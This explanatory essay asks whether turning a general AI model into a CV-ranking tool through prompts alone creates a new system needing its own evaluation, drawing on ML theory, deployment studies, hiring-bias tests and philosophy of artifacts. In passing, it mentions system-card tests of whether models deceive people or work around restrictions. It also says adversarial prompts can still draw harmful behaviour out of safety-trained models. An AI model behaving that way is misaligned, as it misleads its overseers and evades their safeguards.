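# Whether repurposing a deployed AI model through prompting creates a new system that needs its own evaluation

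## What does it mean to repurpose a model by prompting alone?

Repurposing a model by prompting means fitting a general-purpose AI model to a particular use through written instructions or examples alone, without changing the model itself. For example, a company can write a page of instructions that turns a general chat assistant into one that sorts job applications. The same method produces tutors, companion chatbots and customer-service agents. It costs little and requires no programming. It also leaves a gap in the usual safety testing, because the developer tested the general model before the job-application sorter existed.

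### Weights, prompts and templates

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on the text so far and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, a stage known as post-training. Here, "base model" means the model after both stages, since that is what customers get access to. The "original developer" is the organisation that trained the model and made it available.

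A prompt is text given to a model. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, distinguish the user's prompt, which expresses an immediate request, from system-level instructions, which take priority over it and persist across interactions. Standing instructions stored with a deployment are commonly called the system prompt, and the model receives them before any user's message. In their example, a system prompt forbids content about real public figures, and a user asks for a homework essay on Taylor Swift, which the model should refuse if it gives the system prompt priority.

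Several parties can write such instructions for the same model. The original developer sets rules that the others cannot override, an application builder adds instructions for a particular use, and users may store their own preferences. Neumann and colleagues call the result a "prompt stack" and point out that the parties who write it do not fully see one another's contributions.

Many applications use prompt templates so that users don't have to write prompts themselves. A template combines fixed text with placeholders that software fills in for each request. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) extracted 2,163 templates from open-source projects, including some from Uber and Microsoft. One template turns a general model into a music recommender. Its fixed text assigns the role, asks for song suggestions, sets constraints to reduce invented answers and prescribes an output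 format that other software can read. The placeholder holds the listener's request, such as light music for bedtime. The base model, the stored instructions and the interface together make up a prompted system, and whoever writes the instructions is the adapting party.

Telling a model to take on a role does not give it the competence that role requires. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, observe that telling a model to act as a cardiologist may change how it frames a medical question, or even how it answers, without making the answer more reliable. Likewise, a recruiting template that calls the model an expert in hiring gives the firm no evidence that the model can hire.

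### Retrieval, tools and fine-tuning

Adapting parties have other methods too, and they often combine them with prompting.

| Method | What the adapting party does | What changes | In hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Writes instructions or examples | The text the model receives | "Rank these CVs against this job description" |
| Retrieval | Connects a store of documents, from which software adds relevant passages to the prompt | The information available for each answer | The software adds the firm's hiring policy |
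| Tool access | Lets the model operate other software | What the model can do beyond writing text | The model emails the rejected candidates |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on chosen examples | The weights | The model learns from the firm's past hiring decisions |

Only fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so saying that the weights did not change rules out less than it may seem to. An agent with access to a firm's email and personnel files can run on the same weights as a bare chat window. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European regulation think tank CERRE, classes revised system prompts, along with added tools and data sources, as changes to the system. It classes fine-tuning as a change to the model, and the replacement of filters and guardrails as a change to safeguards.

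There is decent evidence that leaving the weights alone is normal practice. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 AI agents (systems in which a model carries out a task over several steps) that were already serving real users. Fourteen of the 20 ran on off-the-shelf models with no further training. Two teams reported that the models already met their needs. Others objected that further training takes a lot of work, and that they would have to pay for it again whenever the model changed. The prompts were mostly handmade. In an accompanying survey, 79% of respondents with deployed systems wrote them by hand, sometimes with a model's help, and about half of the systems used prompts of under 500 tokens, which is less than a page. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

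Pan and colleagues recruited many of their participants through their professional networks, and they warn against treating the figures as fixed prevalence rates. Nine of their 20 cases also used retrieval or something similar, so fewer than 14 relied on prompting alone.

### One CV ranker, three grades

Hiring is a useful example because the instructions are simple and the stakes for applicants are clear. A firm uses a stored prompt template to make a general chat assistant rank job applicants from their CVs. It can do this more or less formally.

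The most casual way to repurpose a model is with a single request, as when someone in HR pastes six CVs into the assistant that the firm licenses for all its staff and asks which candidate looks strongest. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters do this, even where their employer has not approved it, and notes that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get. CERRE describes a milder version, in which HR staff rank the candidates themselves and use the assistant only to summarise CVs or compare skills and degrees. The two uses are hard to separate, because a summary that omits a candidate's best qualification can affect how staff rank that candidate.

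The next grade is a template that the whole firm uses. The HR department writes and stores the instructions once, and every recruiter uses them. Commercial assistants have features for this. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) describes Custom GPTs and Projects, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers configure with their own instructions, documents and actions. OpenAI's Enterprise customers sent about a fifth of their messages through one of these, and the bank BBVA regularly used more than 4,000 custom GPTs.

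Finally, a software company can put the template behind its own interface and sell the result to other employers. The recruiting tool in CERRE's paper could be sold this way. It takes a job description and a batch of CVs, sends them to the general chat system inside a prompt template, and returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate.

The wording could be identical in all three grades, but a mistake would affect more people in some than in others. An employee who gets a silly answer to a single request can ignore it and read the CVs. A flaw in the firm's template affects every applicant until somebody notices it. A flaw in the product does the same at every firm that bought it, and the recruiters there may never have seen the instructions. European law may also treat the grades differently.

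### What developers test before release

In an evaluation, someone gives a model or system a set of tasks under stated conditions, scores the responses by a stated rule, and infers how the model or system will behave in conditions the test did not include. Evaluation transfer is the extent to which that inference holds from one setting to another.

Developers publish their pre-release test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. It covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (such as whether the model deceives people or works around restrictions), the model's own welfare, and capabilities from coding to organic chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)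 covers many of the same topics and adds tests on conversations with under-18s. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests without the safeguards that surround the model in its products, to measure the model's own behaviour.

Anthropic tests for bias, and its card has sections on political even-handedness, a standard question-answering benchmark for bias, and election integrity. The table of contents lists no test of ranking job applicants. A developer cannot test every use that customers will think of, but this means a firm that uses a prompt template to rank CVs will not find the result it most needs.

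Castleman and colleagues show what such a result would look like. They start from a real job advertisement, split its requirements into required and preferred qualifications, and have a model write a CV that meets exactly the required ones. They then make a worse CV by removing some required qualifications, or a better one by adding some preferred ones. In each pair, one candidate has every relevant qualification the other has and at least one more, so nobody can reasonably dispute who should win. Criterion validity is the share of these pairs in which the model being tested picks the better candidate, with a refusal to choose counted as an error. Random guessing scores 0.5. A second set of pairs matches candidates who have the same qualifications but whose CVs carry different signals of race and gender. Discriminant validity is the share of these pairs in which the model declines to prefer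 either candidate, as a valid screener should.

The study tested nine models, all now more than a year old, on 186 job descriptions. Larger and newer models did better, but many of the nine scored no higher than 0.95 on criterion validity. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the better models, averaged 0.96, so it still got about four in every hundred cases wrong. Those cases were designed to be clear-cut, and real shortlists contain few that are as clear.

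*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests for discrimination by adapting a classic method from labour economics, in which researchers send employers matched fictitious applications and compare the outcomes. In this version, language models replace the employers and score 24,024 pairs of Black and white candidates against 6,006 real entry-level job postings. Neither study required access to model weights, and a vendor or large employer could run a similar test on its own template.

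Few adapting parties seem to test this systematically. In 15 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the team had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected answers). These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring, and comparing versions with live users. Human experts did review outputs in most of the deployed systems in the survey. But a recruiter who reads one shortlist at a time would struggle to notice that the tool slightly favours one group across thousands of them.

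### Identity, evidence and responsibility

To decide whether the CV template creates a new system that needs its own evaluation, we need to answer separate questions about identity, evidence and responsibility. The first is whether the CV ranker is a different thing from the chat assistant or the same thing used for a different task. The second is which existing test results still hold for the ranker, and which new ones anybody should want before relying on it. The third is whether the original developer, the party that adapted the model, or the employer that used it is responsible if the ranker wrongly turns people away.

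In a case from CERRE's paper, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Later, without adding any data or functions, it starts using the tool for every job it advertises. By most criteria, the retailer still has the same tool, but it needs new evidence because tests on applicants for shop work do not show that the tool can rank accountants. The vendor built the tool, but the retailer chose to use it more widely, and one can blame the retailer for a bad ranking of accountants without believing that this use created a new system.

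This sorting would be unnecessary if unchanged weights meant that nothing was new, or if a new use meant that everything needed testing again.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presents one model as two products with different safeguards. The inference seems fair for a general tendency of the model, but it does not extend to everything a developer measures. In the tests for its September system card, Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its own chat service improved the handling of harmful requests, even though the weights were unchanged. Castleman and colleagues tried three versions of their prompts and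 got similar scores from each. That is some reassurance to a firm that wants to reword its CV template, but not to one that wants to start ranking people and has only the developer's general results.

Those who want everything tested again are right that organisations using general models for hiring should evaluate them on their own hiring tasks, a point Castleman and colleagues also make. Repeating every test is harder to justify. BBVA would have to repeat some 200 pages of testing for each of 4,000 custom GPTs, though a template for ranking CVs seems unlikely to change the model's knowledge of pathogens. OpenAI's practice falls somewhere in between. When it launched always-on agents called dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra, in late September 2026, it added an appendix about them to the card it had published at the start of the month. Dots involve much more than a prompt, so they would be a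 strong candidate for full retesting if any reuse of a model required it.

Both positions base their conclusion about whether new evidence is needed on whether the system is new. The retailer's case casts doubt on that inference, since the tool needed new tests even though it hadn't changed. The positions are even less help in deciding who is responsible, because even complete new test results wouldn't settle whether the vendor or the retailer owes the rejected accountant an answer.

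## How can a prompt change what an unmodified model does?

A model's output depends on its weights and on the text it receives, so new text can change the output while the weights stay as they are. We can write the model as a probability distribution, p(y | s, x; θ). This is the probability of output y, given instructions s and input x, for a model with weights θ. The model produces one token at a time, so for an output made of tokens y₁ to yₙ,

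p(y | s, x; θ) = p(y₁ | s, x; θ) × p(y₂ | s, x, y₁; θ) × … × p(yₙ | s, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; θ).

When a firm stores a system prompt, it fixes s. This leaves a function of the input alone, f_s(x), which returns a distribution over outputs. A different s gives a different function, even though θ stays the same. Similarly, fixing the first number in a multiplication at 2 gives doubling and fixing it at 3 gives tripling, without any change to multiplication itself.

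Suppose x is a line from a CV, "Managed a ward of twelve nurses, 2019–2023". If the system prompt is "Summarise this candidate's experience in one sentence", the model might put a probability of 0.7 on starting with "The" and almost none on starting with a digit. If the prompt is "Score this candidate from 0 to 9 for the post of hospital accountant. Reply with the number only", the model might put 0.5 on "2", 0.3 on "3" and almost nothing on "The". (The figures are invented.) The weights and the CV line are the same in both cases, but the first prompt leads to a summary and the second probably leads to a rejection.

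Prompting can't make an unmodified model compute every possible function. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) illustrates this with the smallest case, where the prompt, the input and the answer are each one token long. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^V possible functions from input to answer but only V possible prompts. Longer prompts make more functions possible, but the weights θ still determine which functions are available. Fine-tuning replaces θ, and with it the whole set of available functions. If there is a deep difference between prompting a model and changing its weights, this is probably it.

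### Learning from examples in the prompt

The instructions can include examples. A firm might paste ten old CVs into its template, each with the score a recruiter gave it, followed by the new CV. Picking up the pattern from such examples, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

In one of several accounts of how this works, *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats prompting as Bayesian conditioning. Roughly, training teaches the model a set of tasks and how common each one is, and every example in the prompt makes some of those tasks more probable and others less. This explains why a few examples can be enough to change what the model does. It also implies a limit, because examples cannot raise the probability of a task that started at zero. Genewein and colleagues conclude that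 some limits of prompting can only be overcome by tuning the weights.

Better answers after adding examples don't always mean that the model has learned the task. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure what a context is worth by how much more probable it makes the right answers, in bits. On average,

gain = information stored about the query + prior repair − decoding loss.

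Decoding loss is the shortfall when the model fails to use what it has stored. Prior repair is the improvement from correcting the model's general expectations about what answers look like, so a context that carries no information about the query can still help. Chlon and Huang use this to explain an earlier finding that examples with random labels improve performance, because the examples still show the format, the possible labels and the subject. So if the firm's ten scored CVs make the output look more sensible, the model may only have picked up that scores run from 0 to 9 and are mostly low.

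### A prompt as a program

If a model's weights were ideal for the purpose, a prompt could make it do anything a computer can do. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can be prompted to compute any computable function. For each function, there is one prompt that works on every input. Computer scientists call such a system Turing-complete.

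The proof treats the prompt as a program. Qiu and colleagues define a tiny programming language whose instructions move along two tapes of 0s and 1s, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on a digit, or halt. Any computable function can be written in this language and placed in the prompt. They construct weights that execute these programs, recording each step as intermediate text. This adds little overhead, since a computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, needs on the order of t log t steps of text.

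The assumptions are strong, however. Qiu and colleagues chose the weights by hand rather than through training. They assume exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention, and as many intermediate steps as the computation requires. Their result refutes the general claim that frozen weights confine a network to a narrow range of tasks. But it shows only that a general-purpose network of this kind can exist, and it gives no reason to think that a firm's chat assistant is one.

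In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) show that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function from a broad class of reasonably smooth functions, given the right soft prompt. A soft prompt is a list of vectors inserted where the model would normally represent words, so nobody could type one. In their construction, each vector encodes one sample of the target function, and the transformer only averages nearby samples.

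I take this to be a warning against an easy inference.

When changing only the prompt gives a model a new ability, that ability was not necessarily in the weights already. In Hsu and Lai's construction, the weights are noise, and everything specific to the function the model computes comes from the prompt.

### What prompts cannot do

Qiu and colleagues picked weights to suit their purpose, whereas an adapting party has to take the weights it gets. Petrov and colleagues studied this second situation. Their argument turns on attention, the step in which a transformer computes, for each position in the text, a weighted average of information from other positions. Suppose we put one extra token in front of the text and it takes a share α of the attention at some position. The shares of all the other tokens shrink by the same factor, 1 − α, so their ratios stay the same. If "nurses" received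 twice as much attention as "ward" before, it still does. The output at that position changes from t to

t′ = αμ + (1 − α)t,

where μ is a vector that depends only on the added token. In that layer, then, the prompt can pull the output in a fixed direction, but it cannot change which parts of the CV matter relative to one another. Fine-tuning can. Later layers loosen the restriction, because they receive input that the prompt has already altered, though Petrov and colleagues argue that prompting remains less expressive than fine-tuning even there.

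Experiments on small transformers tested the limits of prompting using prefix-tuning, which inserts trained vectors at every layer. Prefix-tuning can do everything an ordinary prompt can and more, so if it can't do a task, an ordinary prompt can't either. A model trained to sort digits in ascending order did so correctly 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning scored 0%. When a model had instead practised four tasks in training (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) without any signal of which was wanted, a prefix could select any one of them with at least 90% accuracy.

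Prefixes could also combine skills. Prefix-tuning reached 93% on a task the model had never practised, which required sorting the digits and then adding one. It reached 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred. In a similar model, a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%, so a shortage of adjustable parameters does not explain the failure.

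Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompting can draw out and combine skills from training but is unlikely to add a completely new one. They acknowledge that they used toy models and leave open how far this limit applies to large ones. A model trained on an enormous body of text has far more skills to combine than one trained on four operations on digits, so the limit may rarely restrict what prompting can do with a large model, even if it applies.

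Qiu and colleagues showed that some transformer exists for which a suitable prompt can always be found. This is consistent with Petrov and colleagues' result that a given transformer may have no suitable prompt for some tasks.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, show that prompts made of ordinary text also have limits. They prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can be steered to every possible set of answers by prompts of manageable length. They also find that a prompt's influence fades over the course of an answer much longer than the prompt. When the prompt is far longer than the answer, the question has little influence, and the model tends to give the same answer to different questions of equal length. These results describe what happens as lengths grow, so a firm can't use them to decide how many words its template should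 have.

Another of their theorems, which matters more in practice, is that finding the best prompt for a task is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A tester who fails to get a behaviour out of a model with fifty prompts has therefore not shown that another prompt would also fail.

Yu and colleagues also bound the gap between a prompt's score on a set of test cases and its true success rate. Their bound covers every prompt up to a given length at once, so it holds even if someone tried many wordings and kept the one that scored best. For a 500-token template and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula requires about 4.7 million test cases to guarantee with 95% confidence that the score is within ten percentage points of the true rate. If somebody wrote the template before looking at the test cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, requires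 only 185. The larger number is a worst case, and firms don't need millions of CVs in practice. But a firm that keeps rewording its template until it scores well should hold back some CVs for a final test.

### Context as a change to the weights

So far, prompting and fine-tuning look like different operations with overlapping results. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the operations themselves are closer than they seem. After each attention step, a transformer multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the attention output without the context and a + δ the output with it. Dherin and colleagues define

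ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying out gives (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ). The model with the context therefore gives exactly the same result as it would without the context if its weights were changed by ΔW. The change has rank 1, meaning that it is a single column of numbers times a single row. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, specifying the change takes 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

A numerical example shows why this works and why it has limits. If an input is multiplied by a weight of 6 and the context adds 1 to the input, an input of 2 becomes 3 and the output is 18. A weight of 9 would give the same output without the context. But an input of 4 becomes 5 and the output is 30, which would require a weight of 7.5 without the context. Likewise, the weight change ΔW depends on the token the model is processing, so in general no single change to the weights reproduces a prompt's effect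 exactly.

Later work brings the result closer to the models people use. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to every position in the text and to later layers. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) cover the designs of Gemma, Llama and several other model families. In one test, they asked a small Gemma model for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and recomputed the weights for every token. At high numerical precision, the altered model produced the same tokens as the original had with the prompt.

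This result shows that, for any single output, "the prompt changed" and "the weights changed" can describe the same behaviour. It does not show that prompting is a form of fine-tuning, because the computer never carries out the weight change, and the identity holds even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Goldwaser and colleagues also warn that being able to describe context this way does not mean the transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

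One can also permanently change the weights to approximate a prompt's effect. Mazzawi, Wunder and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for the one fixed weight change that best approximates the prompt's token-by-token changes across a set of representative examples. Suppose a firm did this successfully with its CV template. The weights would be different, but the ranker would treat applicants almost as before. If new weights make a new system and new prompts don't, then this conversion created a new system, but the template that turned a chat assistant into a ranker did not. That seems backwards, even if the law has practical reasons to draw a line at the weights.

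### Which differences from fine-tuning survive?

When the firm stores the prompt, it mostly removes the difference in persistence between prompting a model and modifying it, which is often the first difference people think of. The CV ranker uses the same instructions for an applicant who applies in March and again in October.

Reversibility is a clearer difference between prompting and fine-tuning. Deleting a prompt restores the model's original behavior exactly. In the sorting experiment, fine-tuning for descending order cut accuracy on ascending order from 91% to 0%. Prefixes that selected one task also cut accuracy on the others to around 0%, but only while they were in place. Fine-tuning can also be undone if someone has kept a copy of the old weights, so the difference depends partly on whether they did.

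A prompt affects only the requests that include it, while fine-tuning affects every use of the altered copy. This gives some reason to expect side effects from fine-tuning in areas that nobody checked. The ranker, though, uses the prompt for every applicant, so the prompt affects every assessment it makes.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) note in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning takes a lot of computation during training, while in-context learning takes a lot during use because the model has to process the examples again each time. They compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. The difference in computation has no bearing on how much the result differs from the base model.

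Experiments disagree about how well prompting can add skills compared with fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues gave 18 open models strings from artificial languages, which the models could not have seen in training, and tested whether they could tell grammatical strings from similar ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language, but the two did equally well on different languages. In-context learning also varied much more from model to model. By contrast, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that, with matched data, in-context learning can generalise more flexibly, partly because fine-tuned models sometimes fail at simple reversals of the facts they trained on.

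Chlon and Huang's test favoured a trained model over an in-context one for predicting air pressure on wings when 128 example designs were available. With 32 examples, it favoured the in-context model in two runs out of three. The evidence supports the view that the two methods are good at different things, and fine-tuning can probably teach a model some skills that prompting cannot. It doesn't support a rule that prompting never changes a model's abilities.

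### Drawing out an ability or adding one

It is more useful to distinguish between drawing out an ability the model already has and giving it a new one. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) offers a way to measure this difference. The hypothesis is, roughly, that a model gains its abilities in its initial large-scale training and that later training mostly makes them accessible. The paper defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance. If that program is very long without access to the model but very short with it, the model must be supplying most of the ability.

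Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to get strong performance from trained models in mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. Good performance often required programs of megabytes or gigabytes before post-training, but afterwards it required less than a kilobyte, about the length of a long paragraph.

On this measure, a short CV-ranking template draws out an ability the model already has. A hundred words cannot contain much knowledge of nursing, accountancy or what makes a good employee, so the ranker's skill must come almost entirely from the base model. If the firm adds forty pages on its own job grades, the prompt also gives the model information it lacked, though the model still needs an existing ability to read and apply rules. The distinction is a matter of degree, and adapting parties can change how much information the prompt supplies without changing the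 model's weights.

If a prompt merely draws out an ability, the model already had that ability when the developer evaluated it. The developer could have found it then, but only by using prompts that brought it out. Similarly, Petrov and colleagues argue that if adversarial prompts can still get harmful behaviour from a model after safety training, the training has probably hidden the skill rather than removed it.

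## Does a new use make a new artifact?

A short template may create a new artifact even if it only draws out an ability that the base model already had, because what a thing can do does not determine what kind of thing it is. A screwdriver can lever the lid off a paint tin, and could do so when it left the factory, but hardly anyone would call it a tin opener. Thomasson (2003) adds, in *Realism and Human Kinds*, that a broken screwdriver is still a screwdriver, and that a metal snow-coaster shaped like a wok is not a wok, even if it would fry vegetables just as well.

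Philosophers call such things artifacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (1999), an entry by Risto Hilpinen, defines an artifact as an object that somebody has intentionally made for a purpose. The object need not be solid, since Hilpinen counts novels and invented languages. The entry that has since replaced it, the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, adds software to the list of candidates. A CV template is therefore an artifact in an uninteresting sense, because somebody wrote it. The harder question is whether the base model, the template and the interface together make up an artifact of a new kind, a CV ranker. (How to count versions of a piece of software is a separate puzzle.)

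### Play-Doh and WD-40

Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, and the manufacturer then sold it as a toy, added colours and made moulds. WD-40 began as a product for displacing water from machine parts. Many people now use it to loosen rust or lubricate hinges, but the basic product has stayed much the same. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) conclude in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that Play-Doh became a toy, while WD-40 is still a water displacer that people happen to use as a lubricant. In their view, a new use changes what a thing is only if that use guides how the thing develops afterwards.

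Grzankowski and colleagues apply this test to training. Post-training shapes a model for uses such as answering questions and giving advice, so they argue that the model is more than a next-token predictor.

If we extend the test to prompts, the results are mixed. When a recruiter pastes six CVs into the firm's assistant, nothing about the assistant develops in response, just as WD-40 doesn't change when somebody sprays it on a hinge. An HR department that rewrites its template whenever the shortlists look wrong is more like the maker of Play-Doh, but it is developing only the template, since it has no access to the weights. So the prompted system may have become a CV ranker even though the base model has not.

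The verdict on WD-40 is open to dispute, however. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, hold that the same aspirin tablet is a painkiller when people take occasional high doses for pain and a blood thinner when they take lower daily doses to prevent clots. If they are right, an established practice of lubricating hinges with WD-40 could be enough to make it a lubricant. Intuitions about familiar products won't settle this, so we need to look at the theories behind them.

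### Intentions and circumstances

Many philosophers classify an artifact by what its maker intended. Solís (2025) calls this view intention-essentialism and describes it as the most widespread account of artifacts. In Thomasson's version, something belongs to an artifact kind only if it results from a largely successful intention to make a thing of that kind. The maker must have a real idea of what such things are like, and if there were earlier makers, that idea must largely match the one some of them had. The maker must also try to give the object the features that matter for being that kind of thing, which can be functional, structural, aesthetic or historical.

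Some attempts to make an artifact fail this condition. Someone who heaps up dirt and calls it a chair has not made a chair, because their idea of a chair is too far from everyone else's. A potter who tries to make a cup and produces a leaky one has made a bad cup, but a potter who only gets clay all over the walls has not made a cup at all.

An HR department that writes a ranking template seems to meet the condition, because it knows what it wants a CV ranker to do and writes instructions to bring that about. The department never trained a model, but Thomasson counts even customers who order a product to a quite specific description as makers. The recruiter with six CVs, by contrast, wants an answer about six people and does not intend to make anything that could give further answers.

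St Bonaventure distinguished four ways of making a book in the thirteenth century, according to Hilpinen's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A scribe copies, a compiler combines other people's texts, a commentator adds explanations to a text that remains mainly someone else's, and an author writes mainly his own. In making the ranker, the department looks most like the commentator. It is responsible for something new, but nearly all the ranker's skill comes from elsewhere.

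One objection to saying that a new use makes a new artifact is that it makes creation too easy. In *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, Koslicki (2023) imagines someone who points at a pen and announces "Let this be a thermometer!" The announcement creates nothing new, not even a faulty thermometer. By the same reasoning, prompting a chat assistant to rank CVs might not create a CV ranker.

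A model responds to its prompt, whereas a pen does not respond to being declared a thermometer. Still, telling a model that it is an expert recruiter comes close to such a declaration, while telling it to score each candidate against the listed requirements gives it a task.

Lynne Rudder Baker puts more weight on circumstances. Her example in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (2009) is a hammer. Two pieces of wood and a piece of steel come to constitute a hammer when they have the right shapes and somebody intends them for pounding. The hammer is a new object that is not identical to the wood and steel it is made of, which still exist. Likewise, one could say that a base model and a stored template constitute a CV ranker while the model remains the same model. This fits the technical facts well, since deleting the template destroys the ranker and leaves the model unchanged.

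Baker's critics have said that this, too, lets us think things into existence. Koslicki, in *The Threat of Thinking Things into Existence*, discusses Dean Zimmerman's example of a piece of driftwood that somebody brushes off, brings indoors and treats as a coffee table. Baker answers that a new object appears only if existing practices support it. We have practices involving tables, so driftwood can come to constitute a table. But nobody can create a "bonangle" by inventing the word and applying it to driftwood, because we have no practices involving bonangles.

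A CV ranker would pass this test, because firms have screened applicants on paper for a long time. Baker distinguishes a thing's primary kind, which is what it most fundamentally is, from the roles it fills. A person who becomes a teacher is still the same person, and no new object comes into existence. It is harder to say whether "CV ranker" names a primary kind, as "hammer" does, or a role, as "teacher" does. If it names a role, the template has given the model a job without creating a new object. Baker admitted to having no general theory of primary kinds, and without one I don't see how to decide the case. The comparison with a job seems right for the single request, but it is less convincing for a product with its own interface, name and price.

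### What people keep copying

Koslicki uses the telephone to argue that later users can sometimes override an inventor's intentions. Alexander Graham Bell may have meant it to be an aid for people with hearing loss, but everyone afterwards used it to talk over long distances. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, goes further and calls the view that function depends on the maker's intentions "fatally flawed".

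Ruth Millikan's alternative bases a thing's function on its history. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that, in her theory, a thing has a direct proper function if people (or natural selection) reproduced its ancestors because of what those ancestors did. Can openers are for opening cans because earlier can openers opened cans, so people made more of them. This explains how a broken can opener can still be for opening cans.

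A new invention has no ancestors to give it a function, so Millikan adds derived proper functions. A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before. The shade has no history, but the mechanism that produced it does, and that mechanism's function is camouflage, so the new shade's function is camouflage too. Similarly, the function of human intentions is to bring about what we intend, so the first can opener gets its function from its inventor's intention. By this reasoning, the HR department's template has the function of ranking CVs from its first day, and if the firm keeps copying it because it ranks well, it also acquires that function directly.

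Beth Preston's account leaves out derived functions and the special role they give to intentions. Preston distinguishes proper functions, which come from a history of reproduction, from system functions, which are whatever things currently do within some larger arrangement. A plate's proper function is to hold food. A plate under a potted plant has the system function of catching water, but it is still a plate. A new use can become a proper function over time if people reproduce the thing because it does the new job successfully. A new invention that doesn't work has neither kind of function.

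The recruiter's assistant is then like the plate under the plant. It is used briefly to rank six CVs and then used for drafting emails again. If it can rank the CVs, ranking is a system function of the assistant but not its proper function. The firm's template also starts with only a system function. Ranking CVs becomes its proper function when people keep and copy the template because it ranks them well.

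That last condition is harder to meet than it looks. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied had no benchmark for their agents. If a firm has never checked whether its shortlists contain the best applicants, it may be keeping the template because it saves recruiters two days of reading. In that case, the template's proper function is more plausibly saving time than picking good candidates, regardless of the purpose stated in its first line.

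People have long made and worn amulets to ward off evil spirits. No amulet has ever succeeded, because there are no evil spirits, but warding them off still seems to be what amulets are for. Preston calls this a phantom function. Similarly, a ranker whose scores had nothing to do with merit could sell for years if it looked authoritative and nobody compared its choices with better ones.

### Use plans

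Houkes and Vermaas approach the question through use plans. A use plan is a series of actions, some of them on objects, that someone takes to reach a goal. For example, the use plan for a coffee machine is to pour in water, fill the filter with grounds and switch the machine on. Using an artifact means carrying out such a plan, and designing means constructing one and communicating it to others. They call it product designing when the designer also describes a new object for the plan.

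People, including users, can therefore design without making anything. Whoever worked out the daily aspirin regimen and passed it on was a designer, even if shops already sold the tablets.

Houkes and Vermaas set four conditions for a person to ascribe a function to an object. The person must believe that the object has the relevant capacity and that the plan for using it reaches its goal partly because of that capacity. They must be able to justify both beliefs, and they must have communicated the plan to others or received it from them. An artifact is of a given kind if somebody intentionally produced it for some purpose and it has a place in a plan that meets these conditions. The producer's purpose can differ from the plan's goal, so a model developed as a general chat assistant can be a CV ranker.

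On this account, the recruiter is only using the assistant, because she carries out her own plan and tells nobody about it. If she emails her prompt to a colleague with a note on when to paste in the CVs, she has started to design. The HR department is designing, because it writes a plan for every recruiter in the firm to follow. It also makes a new object for that plan, the template, so this counts as product designing too. The vendor does the same for customers who may never meet anyone who wrote the template.

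The account is vaguer about when two artifacts count as different. Some people dunk a tea bag in a mug for a few seconds, and others leave it in a pot. These are probably different plans, but Houkes and Vermaas concede that it is unclear whether the tea bags are different artifacts. The retailer that extended its ranking tool from shop jobs to accountancy posts raises the same problem. Thomasson would not be troubled by it, and calls the question of where to draw such lines "relatively boring". A tailor, for example, may distinguish several dozen kinds of jacket where customers see one.

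### Verdicts on the CV ranker

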